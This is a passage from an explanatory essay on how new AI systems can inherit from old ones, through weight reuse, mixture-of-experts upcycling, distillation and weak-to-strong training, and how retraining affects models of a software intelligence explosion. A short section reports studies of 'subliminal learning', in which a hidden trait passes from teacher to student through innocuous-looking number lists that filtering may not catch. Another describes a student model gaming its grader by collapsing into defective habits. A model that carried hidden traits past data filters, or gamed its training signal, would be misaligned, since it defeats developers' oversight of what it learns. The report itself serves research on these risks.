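Adding depth works in a similar way. The developer inserts a layer that passes its inputs on unchanged, and training then gradually makes the layer useful. This requires units that can pass a number on unchanged. The units in the example can, but an older kind, the logistic sigmoid, can't because it squeezes every number into the range between 0 and 1. The method also can't make a layer narrower.

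Chen and his colleagues used a small network's weights to build a larger one for image recognition. They trained the small network, which had about 30% of the usual number of weights in most layers, then widened it to full size. The widened network reached its final accuracy after about 3 million batches. A full-sized network that started from random weights needed about 5 million to reach the same accuracy. The 40% saving doesn't count the small network's training, but a developer replacing an existing system has already done that training.

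Chen and colleagues also tried a more general method, training some of the new network's internal layers to predict the old network's layers. This method would have let a network of any design learn from a network of any other design, but they found no worthwhile speedup and turned to the narrower methods that worked.

### Turning one network into many experts

A developer can also "upcycle" an ordinary dense network, which uses all its weights for every token, into a mixture of experts. The developer copies some of the network's blocks several times to make the experts, adds a router that chooses which experts process each token, and continues training. The new model keeps the old one's knowledge, but it needs more memory and further training before the experts differ from one another.

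*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a test from 2024. Researchers converted a model with a billion weights, already trained on 2 trillion tokens, into one with eight experts, two of which process each token. They compared it with a model of the same design that started from random weights. The converted model was better at first, but the fresh model caught up after about 500 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the original model, and began to pull ahead at around 600 billion.

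The copied experts may be part of the problem, since they start out identical and training has to make them different. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) addresses this by resetting part of the copied weights to random values. Although this discards some of what the old model had learned, models converted this way did much better over hundreds of billions of tokens of training than models converted by earlier methods.

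*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) finds that conversion is more efficient than starting afresh only if the planned further training is below a break-even amount. The advantage of conversion also shrinks as the original model gets larger or has had more training, so conversion helps least with the models that have the most knowledge to pass on.

### Carrying later training over to a new base

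When a developer pretrains a new model, often called a base, it normally has to repeat the post-training as well. It may be able to avoid this by adding the old changes to the new weights:

new post-trained weight = new base weight + (old post-trained weight − old base weight)

If post-training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 in the old model, and the same weight is 0.48 in the new base model, the developer sets it to 0.51. The calculation takes almost no compute.

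*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) reports tests of this on versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Meta's Llama model. Each version's base model followed instructions poorly, but adding the changes from the other version made it follow them well. The resulting model was often about as good as one that had gone through normal post-training. If this also worked for long reinforcement learning runs, a developer could transfer the results of months of training to a new base model in an afternoon.

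Copying fine-tuning changes from an old model to its successor works only if each weight has much the same function in both. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) transfers such changes without retraining, but a difference in the number of layers remains an obstacle. The paper suggests removing unimportant layers from the deeper model or repeating the last block of the shallower one.

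*Heirloom* (2026), a paper on personalized models for phones, describes a failed transfer. After an upgrade of Microsoft's Phi model, only some parts of the old adapter, a small set of added weights, still fit the new base model. Copying those parts raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, which left the model 16.8 points below the same base with the vendor's own adapter.

### OpenAI Five and Rerun

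The best test of inheritance over a long project comes from the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a program called OpenAI Five from June 2018 to April 2019 by having it play against itself.

The builders kept changing the program during those ten months. They gave it new information and new actions, and the game's publisher released new versions with different items and a different map. In August 2018 they doubled the size of the network's main layer, which took the network from 44 million weights to 157 million. They made more than twenty such changes, about one every two weeks, and kept the learned weights each time through a process they called "surgery".

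Most of these operations resembled Net2Net. When the builders added an input, they gave its connections weights of zero, so the input had no effect until training changed those weights. They could not use zeros when they doubled the main layer, because its units feed back into one another and the new units would have stayed identical. They used small random weights instead, and made them as large as they could without making the program play worse.

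Adding new actions took more care. When the builders first let the network control when to pay to revive a dead character, it used the action badly. The rest of its strategy then adapted to games where this mistake was common, and its play got worse. The builders solved this by allowing the action in only a few practice games at first, then slowly raising the share to 100%.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, in April 2019, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. OpenAI had moved it to a new version of the game only eight days before the match, which it could not have done if it had needed to start training from scratch.

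They then trained a second program, Rerun, from random weights, using the final network design and the final version of the game.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | about 10 months, including 180 days of training | about 2 months |
| Computation for adjusting weights | 6.7 × 10²² FLOP | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Result | beat the world champions | won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

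Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting training after each of 20 major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they would probably have made fewer changes in that case. Reusing the old weights also let them test each new idea on an expert player. Some features of Dota 2 matter only in expert play, so they could not have tested those features on a beginner.

Rerun became a stronger player than OpenAI Five with only a fifth of the computation. It was still improving when the researchers stopped training it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off.

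Part of the reason may be that surgery could add parts to the network but could rarely remove them. OpenAI Five kept receiving obsolete inputs, which the builders fixed at constant values. One abandoned experiment left behind 128 learned numbers that no longer served any purpose. While debugging, a team member found that setting them all to zero produced a program that won about 55% of its games against the unaltered version, an improvement that months of training had not produced.

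However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inheritance. Much of OpenAI Five's computation went to old versions of the game and to settings that its builders later dropped. Rerun used the final design and a simpler training schedule, both of which came out of those ten months of work, so it couldn't have been trained first. The fivefold difference therefore includes the computation used to find the right design.

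Training from scratch also caused a problem with one powerful item, the Divine Rapier, which falls to the ground when its owner dies, letting an enemy pick it up. The new program had access to the item from the beginning, but its play got worse once it started using it, and it kept improving only when the researchers banned the item. The researchers suspect that OpenAI Five avoided this problem because it encountered the item later, after training had shifted to rewarding the whole team rather than each character.

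A developer can combine the two approaches. OpenAI reused the old weights while it searched for a good design, then trained from scratch once it had one. This took about twelve months, whereas restarting at every change would have taken 40. If AI research can proceed in the same way, Hawkins's long education is necessary only once for each settled design, and the many small improvements in between don't have to wait for it.

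### Reincarnating RL

Surgery can't turn a network into a completely different kind of network. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) proposed that researchers routinely reuse old systems, whatever their design, instead of training every new one from scratch.

Researchers continued training an old program for playing Atari video games, using a better optimizer and a slightly different learning rule. After only 20 million more frames of play, it matched a program trained from scratch on 400 million. This took a few hours instead of a week, but the old program's small network limited further gains.

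They therefore moved its skills to a much deeper network, which first imitated the old program and then gradually stopped relying on it. The new network overtook its teacher within 5 million frames. An identical network without a teacher had to train for an extra 50 million frames, or about two days, to catch up.

A head start did not always lead to a better result. When the task was to make a simulated human figure run, the inherited program led for the first 10 million steps, but a program trained from scratch had caught up by the end. In another task, steering balloons through the stratosphere, Agarwal and colleagues got the best results by further training an existing controller, which had already trained for 40 days across a wider region. New designs that learned from this controller did better than new designs without a teacher, but none matched further training of the original within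 the researchers' budget.

### Old weights and new learning

In the running task, further training eventually made the old program worse. Researchers call a network's declining ability to learn new things "loss of plasticity". It differs from forgetting, because a network can retain everything it has learned and still be slow to learn something else.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) looks for this problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights. The researchers trained the models on a series of languages and tested how well they could still learn Vietnamese, which was not in the series. Models of every size eventually got worse at learning. The decline began later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. The decline also occurred when the mix of languages never changed, so abrupt changes of task are not the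 only cause.

This could be a serious limit on inheritance. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per weight, a model ten times as large trains on ten times as much text. If the safe length of training grows by less than ten times for each tenfold increase in size, large enough models will reach the point of decline before they finish training. But a model with a trillion weights is more than 3,000 times as large as the largest in the study, so the pattern may not hold that far.

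Partly resetting the old system's weights may work better than erasing them. *FIRE* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 100 million weights trained first on Wikipedia articles and then on a wider mix of text. The longer the first stage lasted, the worse the model did in the second. A complete reset did no better, because it also erased useful knowledge. The best results came from a partial reset, designed to restore the network's ability to learn while keeping most of its knowledge.

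A handicap that appears late in training may matter less in a fast takeoff. If AI systems found a better design every three weeks, each successor would train only briefly before another replaced it, so a head start would matter more than reaching the best possible final performance. But the handicaps could build up over many generations, and the developer might then have to train a new system from scratch.

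### When leading developers start again

Leading developers already build some models from older weights and train others from scratch. In a podcast interview discussed in the forum thread *4.1 is also based on the same base model as 4o*, an OpenAI developer said the company had made the standard GPT-4.1 by changing the later stages of training on an older pretrained model. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implied that no model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a fully retrained base. But a developer can train an old pretrained model on newer text and call the result a new base, so outsiders can't be sure how much each model inherited.

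OpenAI soon started over with GPT-6 Astra. The model is not a modification of any earlier one, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in September under European Union rules. The same summary covers all later releases in the model's lifecycle, which suggests that OpenAI plans to build several models on GPT-6 Astra.

Google follows a similar pattern. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as not based on an earlier model, and lists seven later models based on it, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A series of models can also be built one from another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes that model as based on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

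A model described as "based on" another may not have inherited its weights. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, and if they are smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, their training can't simply have continued from its weights. They may have learned from its answers instead, since Google says it used Gemini 3 models to write some of the family's training data.

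## Teaching a successor with the old system's outputs

Old weights are of little use to a successor with a very different design, but the successor can still learn from the old system's outputs. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued that researchers overlook this because they tend to equate a network's knowledge with its weights. The paper suggested instead thinking of the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network of another design can imitate. Its method, distillation, trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model.

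### What probabilities add to the right answer

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "She poured the soup into a bowl", and the models choose the last word from three candidates:

| Word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| bowl | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| mug | 28% | 2% | 28% |
| shoe | 2% | 28% | 2% |

The ordinary training loss depends only on the probability of "bowl", so it is 0.36 for both students. Student A pays no penalty for thinking that soup goes into shoes more often than into mugs. Distillation compares all the probabilities:

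distillation loss = −(sum over all words of: teacher's probability × ln of student's probability)

This loss is 1.37 for student A and 0.68 for student B, the lowest possible with this teacher. Distillation raises student A's probability for "mug" and lowers it for "shoe", although neither word appears in the text, whereas ordinary training would lower both. A real model chooses among tens of thousands of words, so each position in a text provides many such comparisons.

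A confident teacher may give the wrong answers such tiny probabilities that they hardly affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore brought the probabilities closer together by dividing the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 70%, 28% and 2% become about 56%, 35% and 9%.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested whether a large network's outputs could help train a smaller one to recognize handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test images, and the smaller one made 146 with ordinary training. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

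In another version, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The student could learn about 3s because the teacher's probabilities showed which 2s and 8s looked a bit like one.

### Training on the teacher's text and reasoning

A developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities to match whole sets of them, and the method is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. Without that access, a developer can train the student on text that the teacher writes, where each word is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that over enough text the student is learning towards the same target. However, it gets less information from each word.

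The text can include the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with R1, a 671-billion-weight model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The laboratory collected about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, then used them to train Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

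*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and that OpenAI's o1-mini scored 63.6%. Thinking Machines Lab lists 69.7% for the student with 14 billion weights and 55.5% for the one with 7 billion. The 14-billion-weight student, about a forty-eighth of R1's size, therefore kept most of R1's ability on these problems and beat the recent o1-mini.

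*DeepSeek-R1* reports that creating the examples took only 5,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for one hour). Nearly all the rest went to reinforcement learning. The 147,000 hours don't include pretraining R1's base model or training the students.

DeepSeek also ran large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a model of 32 billion weights. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the distilled version did better. The small model was better at following good reasoning it was shown than at discovering it alone. This matters for Hawkins's argument because trial and error is the part of training that looks most like experience, and the small model learned more from another model's experience than from its own.

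However, all the students were smaller than R1, and they already had general knowledge from their own pretraining before DeepSeek used R1's outputs to teach them reasoning.

### Grading the student's own attempts

A student that learns only from its teacher's text is trained only on situations the teacher gets into. If it makes a mistake the teacher never makes, nothing in its training shows it how to recover, and one error leads to another. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a beginner faces. Reinforcement learning is more like playing without a coach and being told only who won each game.

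In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own attempt and the teacher grades every token:

1. The student writes an answer to a problem.
2. The teacher reads the answer and works out the probability it would have given to each token at that point.
3. The computer compares this with the student's probability. The penalty for a token is ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability).
4. Training makes heavily penalized tokens less likely.

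If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the penalty is 2.3. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, the student must work out how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, and treats the problem as plain arithmetic. The heaviest penalties fall on the words that begin the wrong line of thought. The wrong final number gets almost no penalty, because it follows from what came before.

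The reversed comparison also changes what the student learns. Standard distillation penalizes a student for missing anything the teacher is likely to write, so a small student may spread its probability too thinly. Grading the student's own attempts penalizes it only for what it writes, which encourages it to settle on one good approach and ignore the others, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains. But the student can't get credit for a method it never tries, so developers usually train it on the teacher's text first.

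Alibaba's Qwen team compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation as ways to improve a student that had already learned from a teacher's text. Reinforcement learning raised the student's AIME score from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a bigger relative gap in compute. Reinforcement learning on one model took about 1,243 GPU hours, while training the original model to imitate the improved version took about 57.

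Neither comparison counts the teacher's own training, which took 1,243 hours in the second case.

Thinking Machines Lab is too optimistic in calling this kind of grading "unhackable" on the grounds that a good score always means behaviour the teacher considers likely. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that learned very well which answers its teacher preferred, but narrowed its output to a few defective habits and never learned to reason like the teacher. The same method raised accuracy by 16.2 points with a different pair of models.

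### When distillation saves computation

These savings come from post-training, and pretraining costs far more for many models. The largest controlled study of distillation in pretraining is *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, mainly at Apple. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens, with teachers both larger and smaller than their students. They fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss from its size, the amount of text it learns from and the teacher's loss. Among teachers with the same loss, size made no difference.

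Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beat ordinary training when a teacher already existed and the student had a limited amount of text or computation. Larger students benefited over a wider range of these limits. With enough text, ordinary training always matched or beat distillation. If the computation for training the teacher was included, a developer who wanted only one model was better off training it directly.

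A takeoff fits the favourable case fairly well, because the old system exists anyway. Running it as a teacher can also be cheap. Using the rule of six operations per weight per token for training and two for running:

operations per token = 6 × student's weights + 2 × teacher's weights

If the successor is ten times as large as the old system, using the old system as a teacher adds about 3% to the computation needed for training. If the old system is ten times as large as the successor, training takes more than four times as much computation as it would without a teacher.

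The study is less encouraging about how far the student can go. In the formula, a student with unlimited size and text ends up with exactly the teacher's loss. A few students did beat their teachers, but a developer who relies on the old system alone is training the successor towards a target that the successor is supposed to pass. One solution is to mix the two kinds of training:

total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × distillation loss

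The developer can start with λ near 1, so the successor learns mostly from the old system, and lower it as the successor catches up. Agarwal and colleagues did something similar with the Atari programs that gradually stopped relying on their teachers.

A better teacher can produce a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues saw it when the student was too far behind the teacher to imitate it well. The gap should matter less for a successor that learns more easily than its teacher did.

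### Traits that pass unseen

A student model can pick up more than its training text appears to contain. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the numbers and trained a second model on them. When they asked the second model for its favourite animal, it often chose cats, an effect they called subliminal learning.

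The preference passed to the student mainly when the teacher and student started from the same model. A likely reason is that a change in the weights that makes a network favor cats also slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training a student with the same starting weights to copy those numbers can change its weights in much the same way, so it comes to favor cats too. In a network with different starting weights, the same numbers have no such connection to cats.

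Subliminal learning is therefore a poor way to pass knowledge to a successor with a new design. It could be a safety problem for a developer who builds a successor from the same base model, because filtering the training text might not remove a harmful trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues found the effect fragile in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). It appeared when they trained a small set of added weights but disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that came before a question. In one test, a student whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training and in 13% when given none, compared with 9% for the untrained model. However, Cloud's group had found the effect most reliably with OpenAI's own training service, and Nief and colleagues could not examine how that service works.

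### Data, practice tasks, code and notes

The old system can also help its successor in ways that don't involve imitation, such as producing synthetic data. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* defines synthetic data as any training data that another AI model has at least partly generated.

The old system can try each problem many times and pass on only its correct answers. Suppose it proves a certain kind of theorem once in every 20 tries. In 100 tries, it has a better than 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and a program can discard the failures. A successor trained on the correct proofs may then succeed far more often than once in 20 tries. This works only for problems whose answers can be checked.

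The old system can also build practice tasks, such as thousands of programming jobs with automatic tests. Learning from these tasks is slower than copying answers, because the successor has to practise. But the tests accept solutions that the old system could not have found, so the tasks can remain useful after the successor has surpassed it.

Code can be transferred to a successor without any training. If the old system wrote a faster training program or a better data filter, the successor can use it on its first day. Written notes are nearly as easy to transfer, since a successor can read a record of 500 failed experiments and avoid repeating them. The old system could also write manuals for a new network design, which would help with the shortage of material about new methods that Forethought worries about.

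### Can a student outdo its teacher?

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weak model can teach a strong one. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it answer new questions, and trained a much larger model on those answers, mistakes included. They then trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives their measure of success:

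share of the gap recovered = (strong student − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher scores 60%, its student scores 72%, and the large model trained on correct answers scores 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap between the other two. In the experiments, a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial share of the gap with a teacher only at the level of GPT-2, which is about four years older than GPT-4.

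*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts several explanations that researchers have offered. The student may be able to represent patterns that the teacher can't, or its training may stop before it has learned the teacher's errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to train a student on a weak teacher's answers with very little loss in performance. A separate network uses the teacher's internal activity to estimate which of the teacher's answers are right, and the student trains only on those rated most trustworthy.

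The strong student's extra ability came from its size and its own pretraining, and the weak teacher mostly showed it which task to do. This does not show that old systems can produce better ones just by teaching them. A developer would still have to pay for the pretraining and wait for it to finish.

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, found a way to pass on what a weak model has learned without passing on its weaknesses. They compared a small model before and after reinforcement learning, and used the difference to reward a stronger student:

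reward for a token = ln(probability after reinforcement learning) − ln(probability before)

If practice raised the small model's probability for a token from 10% to 20%, the student gets a reward of 0.69 for that token, even though the small model's probability for it is still low. This method is much like adding an old model's weight changes to a new base, but it uses probabilities instead of weights, so the two networks don't have to match.

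The small teacher scored 51.3% on the 2024 AIME, and one of the students started at 56.7%. Simply imitating the teacher lowered that student's score to about 50%, while rewarding it for the teacher's changes raised it to 63.1%. Four hours on eight chips improved another student as much as at least a week of reinforcement learning on 32 chips had in a different project. A developer could therefore do the slow trial and error on a small, cheap model and transfer the benefit to a large one, though Feng and colleagues tested only students with 7 billion weights or fewer.

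A student can also outperform its teacher by combining the teacher's strengths with its own. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma model on simulated household tasks, with a much larger Gemma model grading its moves. The student's success rate rose from 16.5% to 82.8%, above the teacher's 68.9%, then fell to 73.7% as training continued.

They explain this with a task that requires two correct decisions. The teacher gets each one right 83% of the time, so it succeeds in 69% of its attempts. The student starts at 99% on one decision and 10% on the other, so it succeeds in about 10%. If training quickly raises its accuracy on the weak decision to 83% and barely changes the strong one, the student succeeds in 82% of its attempts. Further imitation then lowers its accuracy on the strong decision to 83% as well, leaving the student no better than its teacher.

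Zhong and colleagues prevented most of this decline by ignoring the teacher's signal whenever it went against a move from a successful attempt. Their students finished up to 20 percentage points above their teachers. *Dr. OPD* (2026) similarly uses the success of the student's own attempts to decide which of the teacher's signals to follow, and its student beat a larger teacher. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), a student with 8 billion weights averaged 76.1% on six tests, while its teacher, with 30 billion weights, averaged 73.8%. With plain on-policy distillation, the same student scored below the teacher.

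Zhong's students and the *Dr. OPD* student improved most from information about whether an attempt had worked, which the teacher did not have. A successor can reach the old system's level with little compute by imitating it, but to go much further it has to find things out for itself.

Distillation can also combine several teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training twelve specialist models and then teaching their skills to one student, with each practice problem sent to the relevant specialist. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes this as an increasingly common practice among leading developers. This method avoids some of the problems with averaging weights, and it saves time. If each specialist needs three weeks of training, teaching one model the twelve skills in turn would take 36 weeks. Training the specialists in parallel would take three weeks, plus the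 time needed to train the student.

This makes it very unlikely that a successor must learn everything from scratch, as Hawkins's argument requires, but training would still take time. Suppose a new design would need 100 days to reach the old system's level without help, and 50 more to improve on it enough to matter. If distillation cuts the 100 days to 10, the total falls from 150 days to 60. Cutting the 10 days to one would still leave 51, because the successor needs the other 50 to learn what the old system hadn't learned.

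### Distillation between rivals

By 2026, governments were arguing about how to stop AI systems of different designs from sharing what they had learned. Yudkowsky had doubted in 2008 that such systems would be able to do this. In September 2026, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

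In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal of training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, was that the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

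People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and the published examples can't settle the question because they show what developers did but not how much worse their models would have been without distillation. The experiments on distillation make a large effect on particular skills plausible, but they give less reason to think that a few thousand answers could replace pretraining.

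Either way, useful knowledge has passed between competitors that share neither weights nor designs. In a takeoff, that would help followers catch up more than it would help the leader move ahead. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Followers would also need the leader's answers, and a company could withhold those by using its best system only for its own research.

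## What retraining does to a model of accelerating progress

A head start from the old system shortens one turn of Good's loop. A fast takeoff needs many turns, each quicker than the last, and having to train a new system each time might prevent that. Tom Davidson addresses this objection in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a short research note that Davidson describes as rough. Davidson assumes that AI has taken over all AI research and that the amount of computing hardware stays fixed, and concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

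### Progress that speeds up or fizzles out

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates the growth model behind the note with an example. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers, which take two months, double the efficiency of AI software. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers. The next doubling takes three papers because the easy ideas have gone, but two researchers can write three papers in a month and a half.

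| Software doubling | Papers needed | AI researchers | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2nd | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 6.75 | 8 | 0.8 |

In the model, the first doubling takes two months, and each later one takes 75% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, after which the software is infinitely good. Real software would reach some limit first.

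If each doubling needed three times as many papers as the last, the doublings would take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress would fizzle out. The dividing line between accelerating and fizzling out is needing twice as many papers, because the doubling of researchers exactly cancels that increase. Progress that fizzles out can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month and each later one took 35% longer, software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

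Davidson measures acceleration with N, the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. A lower N means faster acceleration. In the example with the papers, N is about 2.4. Davidson's rough estimate is 5, but it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

### Time to the model's limit

N also determines how long the explosion lasts. Let S be the level of software, starting at 1, and let τ be the time software would take to double if progress stayed at its starting pace. The pace doubles every N doublings, so:

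growth rate of S = (ln 2 ÷ τ) × S^(1/N)

The time needed for each small increase in S is the size of that increase divided by the speed at which S is growing, which is the growth rate times S. Adding up these times from S = 1 to infinity gives:

time to the limit = (τ ÷ ln 2) × ∫ S^(−1 − 1/N) dS = τN ÷ ln 2

The integral is N. If software starts out doubling every month and N is 5, the explosion takes 5 ÷ 0.69, or about 7.2 months.

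Davidson calculated the same thing with a spreadsheet, and the results are close to the formula's:

| N | Starting doubling time (months) | Formula (months) | Spreadsheet (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8.7 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

They don't match exactly, partly because Davidson's starting doubling times allow for ideas getting harder to find during the first doubling.

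None of these figures includes any time for training.

### Spending a doubling on faster training

Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months of research followed by 3 months of training. Doubling the pace of research cuts the total from 15 months to 9. The developer must also halve the training time to cut the total to 7.5 months.

A developer can do that by using a gain in efficiency differently. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability, the developer can either train a more capable system in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. Davidson therefore adds one to N. Five software doublings double the pace of research, and a sixth halves the training time:

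time with retraining ÷ time without = (N + 1) ÷ N

The explosion takes 20% longer when N is 5 and twice as long when N is 1, so retraining matters most in the most extreme scenarios.

In an example from Eth and Davidson, training starts at two months and methods become 30 times as efficient. The developer could cut training time to a third and use the remaining factor of ten to build a stronger system. If every run took a third as long as the one before, an endless series of runs would take 90 days in total. Takeoff could then be fast even if Hawkins is right that every successor must learn afresh.

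However, adding one to N slightly understates the delay. The extra doubling, spent on training, uses up good ideas just as the others did, but it doesn't improve the AI's ability to find more. Forethought later estimated that doubling AI labour raises the pace of research by a factor of 2^0.3, or 23%. The gain is well below 100% because researchers get in each other's way and the computation for experiments is fixed. If N is 5, each doubling raises the pace by only 15% overall, because ideas become harder to find, which lowers the pace by about 7%. The doubling spent on training therefore leaves research about 7% slower, and making up for that takes another half a doubling. The total rises from 5 doublings to 6.5, so the explosion takes 30% longer instead of 20%.

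In general, if doubling AI labour multiplies the pace of research by 2^p:

doublings needed with retraining = N × (1 + p)

The percentage delay then depends on p, not N. Adding one is right only if ideas never get harder to find. The extreme case of N = 1 also can't occur when p is 0.3, since N would be 3.3 even if ideas never got harder to find.

### The spreadsheet with retraining

Davidson also built a spreadsheet that includes retraining. It starts with a human-level system that has just finished a 100-day training run of 10²⁹ FLOP. From then on, half of the chips go to research and half to further training. As methods improve, each new training operation adds more to the total "effective" training compute, and the AI's productivity rises in step with that total.

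At first, the researchers would need 60 days to double all the research done so far. For the case where N is 3, two equations capture the process, with research and productivity both starting at 1:

daily gain in research = productivity ÷ 60

daily gain in productivity = 0.005 × research¹·⁵

The 0.005 is the fraction of the original training run that half the chips can repeat each day. The exponent means doubling total research makes training 2.8 times as efficient.

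| Days after the first run | Effective training in Davidson's table | Multiple of the start | Multiple from the equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 13 | 13 |

The note's text gives higher figures, more than 3 times at 100 days and 100 times at 200, but the equations agree with its table instead.

Davidson ran the spreadsheet for several values of N, then repeated most of the cases with a first training run of 30 days:

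| N | Months without retraining | Months with a 100-day first run | Months with a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion more than three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if that run takes 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months if training still takes about three months when AI takes over the research.

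These delays are much longer than the 20% in the theoretical analysis. Davidson says this is because the theory assumes developers shorten training gradually as progress speeds up, while the spreadsheet starts with research already about ten times as fast as in 2025 but training no faster. After 60 days, a day of training adds three or four times as much as it did at the start. But the AI is only 1.6 times as productive, because most of its training still dates from the original 100 days and so doesn't use what the researchers have discovered since.

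So the delay depends on how quickly AI takes over AI research. If it happens suddenly, developers will have had no reason to shorten training beforehand, and the spreadsheet gives the better estimate. If it happens over several years, they can adjust training along the way.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the delay remains large even with a 30-day first run. When N is 3, adding one to N makes the predicted explosion a third longer, but in the spreadsheet it takes twice as long. The rest of the delay comes from how the spreadsheet treats AI labour. Its results fit a p of 1, meaning that twice as much AI labour does twice as much research. Losing labour to faster training then slows research far more than it would with a p of 0.3. With a p of 1, the corrected formula predicts that retraining will double the length of the explosion, which is close to the spreadsheet's result with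 a 30-day first run.

The first training run may also be longer than the assumed 100 days. Epoch AI's trend implies that the leading training runs will last about seven and a half months, or 225 days, by the end of 2026. With a first run of 100 days, the two equations reach their limit after about 15 months, close to the spreadsheet's 16. With a first run of 225 days, they reach it after about 21 months.

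### Testing the assumptions

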